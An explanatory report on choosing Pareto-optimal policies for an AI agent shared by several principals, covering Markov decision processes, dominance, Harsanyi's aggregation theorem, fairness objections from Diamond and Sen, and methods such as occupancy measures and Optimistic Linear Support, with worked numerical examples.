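# Pareto-optimal policies for an AI agent serving several principals with conflicting goals

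## The problem: one agent, several principals

An AI agent may have to act for several people, firms or states at once. Economists call these the agent's principals, and they may want different things. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chief executive who tells the company's AI assistant to halt development of a new model and draft an announcement to all staff. An engineer tells the same assistant to continue development and post progress updates to a personal blog. The assistant cannot do both, so at least one of them will get less than they asked for.

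Rank probably settles that case, but not the two that *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts from. In the first, a couple gives their domestic robot conflicting commands. In the second, two nations are deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. In both, someone has to choose a single policy for the machine, meaning a rule that fixes what it will do in every situation it may meet, and each principal would order the candidate policies differently. The design problem is to choose a policy and justify the choice.

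Shared agents are already on the market. SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, offers *Team Bots* (2026). Team members share each agent's files, software connections and instructions, but each person's conversations with it stay private.

### Policies and what they are worth

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward that the agent collects as it acts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less.

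Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a corridor of three cells as an example. A robot can try to step left or right. Each try succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 on entering the right-hand cell, where the run ends, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Let the value of the policy "always step right" from the middle cell be $V$. The robot either reaches the right-hand cell at once or stays put and faces the same problem one step later, so $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.976.

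With several principals, the states, actions and transitions can stay the same, but each principal has a separate reward function. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) set the problem up this way in *Policy Aggregation*. Suppose the corridor run also ends at the left-hand cell, and a second principal earns 1 when the robot enters that cell. Always stepping right is now worth 0.976 to the first principal and nothing to the second, and always stepping left is worth the reverse. With one reward function, the policy with the higher value was better. Now each policy has a pair of values, and one policy can be better for the first principal but worse for the second. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the values give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of policies can be ranked from the values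 alone and the rest require further information about whose gains, or which gains, to put first.

Real agents rarely see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one reading of "left" raises the probability that the object is in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. Because the agent never sees the state, it has to base its actions on its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far.

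Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, therefore define a policy as a rule that takes the full history at each step and returns a probability for each available action. They also drop the assumption that value accrues step by step. Principal $j$ has a utility function $U_j$, which attaches a number to each whole sequence of states $\bar{s}$, and judges a policy $\pi$ by its expected utility:

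$$\mathbb{E}[U_j;\pi]=\sum_{\bar{s}}\mathbb{P}(\bar{s};\pi)\,U_j(\bar{s})$$

A principal's expected utility under a policy is found by multiplying the utility of each possible course of events by its probability under that policy, then adding the results. Critch and Russell let the principals use different probabilities in this sum. That complicates matters considerably, so the simpler case, in which the principals share the same probabilities, comes first. The zero and the unit of each utility scale are arbitrary. Doubling all of one principal's utilities doesn't change how that principal ranks policies, so a 7 for one principal and a 7 for another need not mean that the two are equally satisfied.

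A deterministic policy fixes one action for every history, while a randomised policy may choose by tossing a coin. With a single reward, randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average over the policies in it. With two principals, there may be no policy that is best for both. In the corridor, if the robot tries right once and goes left from then on if that step fails, the expected rewards are about (0.8, 0.18). Under any deterministic policy, the principal who gets the first attempt ends up with at least 0.8 and the other with at most 0.18, so an even split is impossible without randomising. Tossing a fair coin at the start to decide who gets the first attempt gives each principal about 0.49.

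In Critch and Russell's model, the agent may start by choosing at random among several policies, with fixed probabilities, and it then follows the chosen policy to the end. The principals might not accept this. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random, and the designer of a shared agent may have to rule out lotteries for a similar reason.

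### Dominance, and a running example

Some principals disagree only in part, and we can describe what they agree on using dominance, an idea that goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every principal at least as much expected utility and gives at least one of them more. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of expected-utility combinations that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) gives the same definitions for an agent with several objectives.

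Take two people, Ana and Ben, who share an assistant. It must pick one of five plans, and their utilities are as follows.

| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 9 |
| S | 5 | 4 |
| T | 4 | 7 |

Ana and Ben agree on only one of the ten pairs of plans. Both prefer Q, which gives Ana 7 and Ben 6, to S, which gives Ana 5 and Ben 4, so Q dominates S. They disagree about every other pair. P is Ana's favourite and Ben's last choice, and R is the reverse. If the assistant switches from Q to T, Ana loses 3 and Ben gains 1. If it switches from S to T, Ana loses 1 and Ben gains 3. If the assistant can choose only a single plan, dominance therefore rules out S and leaves P, Q, R and T.

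Lotteries count as policies too, if the principals allow them. Choosing between P and R with a fair coin gives Ana an expected utility of 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2) and Ben 5. This lottery also dominates S, but Q dominates the lottery. A plan that no other single plan dominates can still be dominated by a lottery over two others, so allowing lotteries may shrink the set of Pareto-optimal plans.

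Pareto optimality also has a weak form, which requires only that no available policy be better for everyone. Suppose the assistant had a sixth plan, worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben. P dominates it, because P gives Ana the same and Ben one more. But no plan gives Ana more than 10, so none is better for both of them, and the sixth plan is still weakly Pareto optimal. The literature does not always use the term consistently. Critch's 2017 paper defines "Pareto optimal" in a way that amounts to the weak form, while Critch and Russell's paper of the same year uses the strong one. Alamdari and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which a policy is ε-Pareto optimal if no other policy gives every principal at least ε more and at least one principal more than ε more. In this report, "Pareto optimal" without a qualifier means the strong form.

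### Problems that look similar

In a game, each agent picks its own action and cares about its own payoff. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with (1, 1), although (3, 3) was available and dominates it. A single agent that controlled both moves and acted for both players would have no reason to choose (1, 1). The designer of such an agent can pick any feasible policy and has to decide which one should serve the principals, whereas game theorists have to work out what separate agents will do.

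People can end up in a game just by buying separate agents. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, gives the example of Alice's security-focused coding agent and Bob's code-quality agent. Both agents can edit everything in the same software repository, and neither owner has authority over the other's agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared separate agents with a shared one in four simulated environments built around everyday tasks, and the group did worse with separate agents in all four. This is a reason to take the one-agent arrangement seriously, although the users were simulated too, so the study doesn't show whether real people would accept the shared agent's compromises.

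The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a team of agents that share a reward and a purpose can often be treated, in theory, as one agent, so the number of machines matters less than it seems to.

The mathematics is almost the same when one person has several goals. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the manager of a water reservoir wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and the model has one reward for each. The manager can look at the available combinations and say which is best, and a utility function that turned each combination into one score would rank every policy. Ana and Ben have no shared preferences that could rank the policies this way, and Ana's gain does nothing to make up for Ben's loss. Ben can also exaggerate his preferences, a practical problem that the manager's separate goals don't raise. Hayes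 and colleagues come close to the many-person case when they add farmers downstream and residents on the shore. They advise computing a set of good policies and letting a local council or a government choose. The council or government is then the principal, and the farmers and residents are stakeholders affected by its choice.

An agent that haggles with suppliers for one firm also faces conflicting interests. But it treats the suppliers' wishes only as facts to predict and work around, and it would leave them worse off if that helped the firm. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for office assistants. An assistant that collects information from several colleagues to serve a single user has one principal, however many people it talks to. The principals are the parties whose expected utility counts when someone judges the policy.

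### Where the question came from

Most of the relevant ideas are old. For more than two centuries, economists and philosophers have studied how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, a field now called social choice theory. John Nash founded the formal theory of bargaining in 1950. John Harsanyi's theorem, from the same decade, connects Pareto optimality with maximising a weighted sum of utilities.

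Planning with several objectives has a separate history in operations research. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a method from Chelsea White and Kwang Kim's work in 1980. They turned a decision process with several objectives into a POMDP with one, by supposing that only one of the objectives is real and that the agent does not know which. Critch's 2017 paper has a very similar construction, in which a weighted coin toss decides whose version of the problem is the true one and the agent does not see the result. The policies that are best for this combined problem, under some choice of weights, are the Pareto-optimal ones in Critch's (weak) sense.

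Critch objected that none of the earlier work dealt with one agent acting over time for parties who hold different beliefs. The motive was safety, because two parties who cannot agree on a policy for a shared machine will probably each obtain their own. A couple would then have two robots working against each other, and two states could enter an arms race that leaves each less time to check that its system is safe. Making the shared machine easier to bargain over should make such outcomes less likely. Critch and Russell then restated the problem for principals of any kind and for any agent that follows a policy, including a corporation. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent based on the theory and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

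*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends an existing model, in which a robot helps one human while learning what that human wants, to several humans. The robot and the human share a goal in the original model, but with several humans, the robot pursues an aggregate of everyone's utilities while each human pursues their own, so a human may gain by misleading the robot.

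The other was a long research agenda that Critch wrote with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). It classifies cases by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems, so the couple with the robot is "multi/single" delegation and Alice and Bob with their coding agents are "multi/multi". Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful system with one principal is unlikely to stay that way, because outsiders will want a share of the control and its builders may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. This is a conjecture about incentives, and today's shared office agents are weak evidence for it, since they have several principals because vendors sell them to teams.

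The language models inside such agents are mostly trained as if they will serve one user. Yang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which normally put every instruction under a single "user" role, and to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs and typically reduces those judgements to one score. None of the interfaces they tested had separate roles for different users, so they put everyone's messages under one role and labelled each message with its sender.

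## Why Pareto optimality is the usual target, and what it leaves open

Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant is about to carry out plan S, worth 5 to Ana and 4 to Ben, when it could carry out plan Q, worth 7 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Both prefer Q, so choosing S would give up a gain that neither objects to. This is the basic argument for Pareto optimality. It assumes that the utilities cover everything the principals care about. If Ben minded Ana doing well, his utility for Q should already be lower to reflect that.

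The assistant can reject S without deciding whether Ana gains more than Ben from switching to Q. Q would still dominate S if all of Ben's utilities were multiplied by 100. Ng writes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse the conditions for Pareto optimality without comparing one person's utility with another's, but that they need the comparison for questions about equality and distribution. Avoiding the comparison is convenient when the principals are, say, a firm and a government, because it is hard to see how to measure the satisfaction of both on one scale.

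Critch and Russell add a practical argument. They expect people to replace separate systems with shared ones only if sharing is attractive to each party, and they argue that systems close to Pareto optimality are more likely to be attractive enough for people to switch. Shared systems could include office software that a whole team controls, household robots that answer to the family rather than to one member each, and a security system that several companies or nations run together.

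This is a conjecture about how states and firms behave, and it supports Pareto optimality only indirectly. A policy that gives one nation everything it wants can be Pareto optimal, but the other nation would still build its own system. Sharing requires that each party do at least as well as it would alone. If a shared policy meets that condition, any policy that dominates it does too, and serves at least one party better. Moving to a Pareto-optimal policy that dominates the current one therefore never makes the deal less attractive, at least if the parties can understand and check the new policy as easily as the old one.

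### Harsanyi's theorem

Researchers often go straight from Pareto optimality to a weighted sum of utilities, and cite a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem is about rankings of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a known probability. Each person has a ranking of the lotteries, and there is also a ranking for the group. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.
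2. The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list the four axioms in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness means that the ranking covers every pair of lotteries. Transitivity means that whenever lottery A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two is better. Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture is worse. If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility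 function.

It follows from the three assumptions that the group's utility for any lottery $p$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$U_G(p)=c+\sum_i w_i\,U_i(p)$$

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a choice that matters only to a sociopath, in which the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The usual remedy is the strong Pareto condition, which requires the group to find one lottery at least as good as another if everyone does, and strictly better if someone also finds it strictly better. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) shows that the group satisfies the strict part of this condition exactly when all the weights can be positive.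 The weights need not be unique. For example, if two principals have identical preferences, only their combined weight matters.

Harsanyi's results also assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the results hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but don't extend to uncertainty, where people may form their own. Handling principals with different beliefs therefore requires a different theory.

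Epstein and Segal (1992) note in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but later authors supplied rigorous ones. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version for two people needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob each receive one piece of fruit, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's utility scale, a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is the number $a$ that makes her indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, $s$, is defined the same way. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The problem is to find $x$, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

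Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be indifferent as well. The group values a lottery at its expected utility, so if $g$ stands for the group's utility,

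$$\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12\,g(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12\,g(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Now take the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Ann would be just as happy with a banana at probability $a$, and Bob gets a coconut in any case. The group is therefore indifferent too, and its utility for this outcome is $a$ times $w_A$, where $w_A$ is its utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the other outcome is worth $s$ times $w_B$. Putting these into the equation and doubling both sides gives

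$$x=w_A\,a+w_B\,s$$

The theorem doesn't require the story's assumption that Ann and Bob can receive fruit separately. Pareto indifference means that the group's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. When lotteries are mixed, the utility of the mixture is the average of the lotteries' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This holds for each individual and for the group, so the group's utility must be a linear function of the individual utilities.

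An egalitarian would object to this proof. With the first coin toss, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get coconuts. With the second, one of them always does well and the other badly. Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer the first, even though neither Ann nor Bob cares which one the group uses. Greaves lists this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* among the reasons for rejecting ex ante Pareto conditions, which apply before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. The objection seems weaker for a shared agent than for a theory of justice, because a designer who acted on it would be overruling the principals on a matter where they agree.

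The theorem derives the weights from the group's ranking and provides no way to choose them. Peitler and Schlag (2024) add axioms for this reason in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. The weights also depend on the units of utility. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the group's ranking stays the same, so we can't say whether two principals have equal weights until we fix the units of their utilities.

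Harsanyi took the result as a defence of utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that the older utilitarians' word "well-being" was probably too imprecise to pick out one scale, in which case Harsanyi was free to propose one. Hosoya's findings partly support the critics. Hosoya compares Harsanyi's utilities with another kind, which measures how strongly a person feels about each improvement, and proves that if the assumptions behind both theories hold, each person's two utilities must coincide. Since the two kinds seem to be different things, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it appears. A designer who only wants to respect the principals' preferences between policies can ignore this dispute, but it becomes hard to avoid once the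 designer tells them that a particular set of weights is fair.

### The geometric fact, and the trouble with zero weights

AI papers often credit Harsanyi with a different result, one that doesn't involve a group ranking. Critch and Russell attribute to him the result that, when the principals share their beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Their proof is geometric. If the agent may randomise among policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve for two principals fill a convex polygon. Through any point on the polygon's Pareto frontier, one can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

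If Ana has a weight of $w$ and Ben has a weight of $1-w$, plan P has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is above 5/8, R when it is below 3/8, and Q in between. No value of $w$ gives T the highest sum. If Ana and Ben allow lotteries, T is not Pareto optimal, because a fair coin toss between Q and R gives them 4.5 and 7.5 on average, which dominates T's 4 and 7. If they rule lotteries out, T is Pareto optimal but still maximises no weighted sum, so the geometric fact fails.

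Under Harsanyi's assumptions the group has one ranking, and Pitis points out that the same weights then apply in every state and to every policy. The geometric fact only guarantees that each Pareto-optimal policy matches some set of weights. The principals could choose a policy that matches equal weights from one set of options and a policy that matches weights of nine to one from another, and both would be Pareto optimal. John Nash's well-known bargaining method always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome, but Peitler and Schlag observe that its choices cannot come from any group ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions therefore cannot use it.

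The designer is free to change the weights, but not between parts of a single policy. Suppose Ana and Ben face the same five plans on each of two days, their utilities add up over the days, and they decide to take turns. The assistant carries out P on Ana's day and R on Ben's, and each plan is Pareto optimal for its day. Over the two days Ana gets 12 and Ben gets 10, but choosing Q twice would have given them 14 and 12. Taking turns leaves both of them worse off here, even though it looks fair, so the designer has to apply the Pareto test to the policy as a whole.

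A smaller problem is that a policy can maximise a weighted sum and still be dominated if one of the weights is zero. The sixth plan from the earlier example is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and P dominates it. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0, both plans score 10, and an agent that maximises the weighted sum may pick either. Critch and Russell present a policy as Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum, with zero weights allowed. Under their own strong definition of Pareto optimality, only one direction holds: every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum, but a policy that maximises one may be dominated. Both directions hold under the weak definition in Critch's paper.

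If every weight is positive, the problem disappears, because any policy that dominated the chosen one would have a higher weighted sum. If the achievable pairs form a polygon, positive weights can also reach every Pareto-optimal point. On a curved frontier they may not. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) connects this difficulty to a standard distinction in optimisation theory. If the achievable pairs fill a quarter of a disc, for example, Ana's best point is Pareto optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only if Ben's weight is zero. The agent can still find it safely by maximising Ana's utility first and then using Ben's to break any tie.

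### Groups that nearly satisfy the Pareto condition

A committee will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference by a small margin, and a trained agent is unlikely to have learned to respect unanimity perfectly. Nascimento's main result, which first appeared in 2025, covers such cases. It allows the group's utility for $x$ to fall below its utility for $y$ by at most a small number $\epsilon$ when every person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. Nascimento proves that the group's utility meets this condition exactly when it stays within $\epsilon/2$ of a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with non-negative weights, plus a constant. The bound is $\epsilon/2$ because the difference between the group's utility and the weighted sum varies by at most $\epsilon$ across options, and the constant can be chosen to centre that range on zero.

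In one of Nascimento's examples, with numbers filled in, two people have opposite preferences over three outcomes. The first wants outcome 1, the second wants either of the others, and neither cares about the difference between outcomes 2 and 3. A decision-maker acting for them assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. It prefers outcome 3 to outcome 2 by 0.1 although both people are indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference. If the second person's utilities are 0, 1 and 1, multiplying them by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each within 0.05 of the decision-maker's utilities. If the decision-maker instead gave outcome 2 a utility of 0, it would violate Pareto indifference by 1, the full range of its utilities, and no weighted sum of the two people's utilities would be a useful approximation.

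So Harsanyi's conclusion still roughly holds when a group breaks the Pareto condition slightly. The result is less reassuring for a principal with a small weight, because $\epsilon$ is a distance on the group's scale. Suppose the group chooses $x$ when $y$ would have been better for Ben and no worse for Ana. Ben's missed gain, multiplied by his weight, can be as much as $\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01, he could miss up to 10 units of his own utility. Nascimento also shows that the obvious way of relaxing the strong Pareto condition doesn't guarantee positive weights, so a principal's weight may even be zero.

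### Optimal need not mean better for everyone

Plan P gives Ana 10 and Ben only 1, but it is still Pareto optimal because every plan that gives Ben more gives Ana less. A dictatorship, in which the agent always does what Ana likes best and considers Ben only when she is indifferent, is also Pareto optimal, however badly Ben does.

Peitler and Schlag discuss an extreme case, taken from Pearce, of a choice between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Almost everyone would readily choose the second. But the four children prefer the first option and the fifth prefers the second, so neither option dominates the other. To explain why the second is better, one has to compare the loss of a toy with the loss of a life, and the Pareto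 criterion leaves such comparisons out.

The word "optimal" can also mislead, because switching to a Pareto-optimal plan can leave a principal worse off than before. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one principal better off and none worse off. If the assistant currently follows plan S, switching to P would take Ben from 4 to 1, so the switch is not a Pareto improvement even though P is Pareto optimal. Of the four plans that no other plan dominates, only Q is better than S for both principals. A Pareto improvement need not lead to a Pareto-optimal policy, either. The coin toss between P and R is better than S for both principals, but Q dominates it.

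The two nations in Critch and Russell's argument could each act alone, so a designer who wants both to take part should look for a policy that is Pareto optimal and also leaves each nation better off than it would be alone. But requiring that every principal be better off gives each one a veto, including one who benefits from an unfair starting point.

Dominance is also of little use when the principals don't know what they want. Suppose Ana prefers one policy to another and Ben can't compare them. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, because they don't share a preference. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that Ana and Ben still agree that the second policy isn't at least as good as the first, in the sense that neither of them thinks it is. They propose that the group should respect this kind of agreement too. In their model, an undecided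 person has several utility functions, one for each view that the person finds plausible. If everyone's utility functions all rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the proposal implies that for every combination of utility functions, one from each person, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of them. The group therefore can't resolve Ben's indecision by ignoring one of his views.

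### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) raised an early objection to Harsanyi's second assumption, that the group should follow the expected-utility axioms. In Epstein and Segal's account of Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A outright or toss a fair coin for it. With equal weights, giving it to A scores 1 + 0 = 1, and the coin toss scores ½ + ½ = 1. A government that maximises the weighted sum is indifferent, although many people would say the toss is fairer because it gives B a chance.

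The same question arises with the corridor robot. The two principals' expected rewards add up to about 0.98 whether one of them is certain to get the first attempt or a coin toss decides who gets it.

Epstein and Segal respond by replacing the group's independence axiom with a weaker symmetry condition and adding a preference for randomising. If the group is indifferent between two options but some members prefer one and some the other, it strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions lead to a score that is quadratic in the individual utilities. One such score is $u_A+u_B+u_Au_B$. Giving the good to A scores 1, and the coin toss scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. If A wins with probability $p$, the score is $1+p(1-p)$, which is highest when the coin is fair.

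According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but still defend the preference for randomising. Their score would cause a problem for an AI agent that recalculates at each step. Once the coin has landed in A's favour, handing over the good scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25, so the agent will keep tossing and never hand over the good unless it commits to the first result. An agent that maximises a weighted sum has no such reason to toss again.

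The best reply is probably the philosopher John Broome's, which keeps the weighted sum and describes the outcomes more carefully. Losing a fair coin toss is a different outcome for B from never having had a chance, and if the second is worse for B, the utilities should reflect that. Critch and Russell's model allows this because each principal's utility depends on the whole course of events, which can include whether anyone tossed a coin. The designer then has to find out how much the principals care about procedures as well as results.

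Even if these replies fail, the objection is not an argument against Pareto optimality itself. Giving the good to A, giving it to B and tossing a coin are all Pareto optimal, so a designer who finds the toss fairer can choose it and still have a Pareto-optimal policy.

### Sen's conflict between Pareto and rights

In 1970 Sen raised a problem for the Pareto condition. In his example, two men have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man read it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

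Suppose each man has the right to decide about his own reading. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so his right rules out his reading it. The second man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his right rules out leaving it unread. Respecting both rights therefore leads to the second man reading the book. But both men would rather the prude read it, so the Pareto condition rules out the second man reading it. Each of the three options is worse than one of the others, so the group has no best choice. Sen proved that no method of ranking options can satisfy the Pareto condition for all possible preferences and also give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each.

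A shared assistant could run into this whenever its principals have strong views about each other's private lives. If it manages a couple's meals, each of them may care more about what the other eats than about their own food.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights should limit the options a group ranks, not enter into the ranking. A designer who follows Nozick would look for a Pareto-optimal policy among those that leave private matters to the person concerned, and would accept that some excluded policy might suit everyone better. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed another reply the same year, that people can waive their rights. The prude could agree to read the book on condition that the other man leaves it alone, and both would get an outcome they prefer without anyone overriding them. Sen doubted that this solves the problem, because enforcing such a deal would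 mean checking what someone reads in private.

For a shared agent, the two replies are fairly compatible. The agent can let each principal decide their own private matters by default, and make an exception only when the principals concerned have agreed to it. It will then sometimes follow a dominated policy because the principals haven't made a deal that would have suited them all. That seems acceptable, since it keeps one person's opinions from governing another's private life.

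## Working out which trade-offs are available

Ana and Ben's assistant has only five plans, so they can compare them all by hand. Most agents have too many policies for that. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies that choose one fixed action for each state, before counting those that randomise or depend on past events. The designer needs a way to find the frontier without checking every policy.

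### Counting visits

A policy's occupancy measure is a table of how often the agent takes each action in each state when it follows that policy. The entry for state $s$ and action $a$ is an expected number of times, with later steps counting for less:

$$x_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the last term equals 1 if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Kubo and colleagues also multiply each entry by $1-\gamma$, which makes the table add up to 1 when the run never ends. Principal $j$'s expected return, meaning the total discounted reward, is then

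$$J_j(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r_j(s,a)$$

The same table serves every principal. Only the rewards differ, and each principal's return is a linear function of the table.

In the corridor from the first section, the robot starts in the middle cell and keeps trying to leave it, succeeding with probability 0.8 each time. The expected discounted number of tries is $1/(1-0.2\times0.9)$, or about 1.22, whichever way it steps. A policy can only divide those tries between right and left. If the robot always tries to go right, the first principal gets 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.976. If it tosses a fair coin before every try, each direction gets 0.61 tries and each principal gets about 0.49. Tossing one coin at the start and always following the result gives the same expected discounted number of tries in each direction, and so the same returns.

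A table is achievable if the visits to each state match the arrivals. For every state, the discounted visits must equal the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations correspond to some policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. The equations are linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. If one policy gives the principals (7, 6) and another gives (2, 9), there is a policy for every point on the straight line between them.

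The achievable returns therefore form a convex polytope, the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions. (The tables form one too, and one method of voting over policies measures volumes inside it.) *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that deterministic policies achieve all the corners of the polytope of returns. This description depends on rewards that add up over steps and on an agent that sees the state. Under Critch and Russell's more general utilities, choosing a policy by lottery at the start still makes the set convex, but the table would need a row for every possible history.

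Because the set is convex, a search over weights can in principle reach the whole frontier, as shown in the last section. For each weight $w$ on Ana's reward, the designer combines the two reward functions into one, $w\,r_A+(1-w)\,r_B$, and runs any standard single-reward method.

In practice, the search mostly returns corners. Every policy in the corridor is Pareto optimal because the two returns always add up to 0.976, but any weight above 0.5 leads to "always right" and any weight below it to "always left". At exactly 0.5 all the policies tie, and the even split is only one of them. Kubo and colleagues saw the same thing in a test problem with four states and two actions, where the weighted sum recovered only corners across 100 sets of weights.

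### Finding the corners

Optimistic Linear Support is an established method for finding corner policies one at a time. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, extend it, and Hayes and colleagues trace it to an older algorithm for POMDPs. A plan worth $a$ to Ana and $b$ to Ben scores $wa+(1-w)b$, which is a straight line when plotted against $w$. On the five plans, the method works like this:

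1. Find the best plan at each extreme. At $w=1$ it is P, which scores 10, and at $w=0$ it is R, which scores 9.
2. Find where the known plans tie. P scores $1+9w$ and R scores $9-7w$, so they tie at $w=0.5$ with 5.5 each.
3. Work out how much better an unknown plan could be at that weight. The best possible score is a convex function of $w$, so at 0.5 it can't exceed 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. That leaves room for a gain of up to 4.
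4. Solve the problem at $w=0.5$. The answer is Q, with 6.5.
5. Repeat at the new ties. Q scores $6+w$, so it ties with R at 0.375 and with P at 0.625. Nothing beats the known plans at either weight, and the search ends.

Solving the problem five times was enough to recover the ranges of weights from the last section. The method never returned T, because T scores at least 0.5 below the best plan at every weight. When there are several ties to check, the method starts with the one where the score could improve most. This order matters because each solve in a realistic problem is a complete training run.

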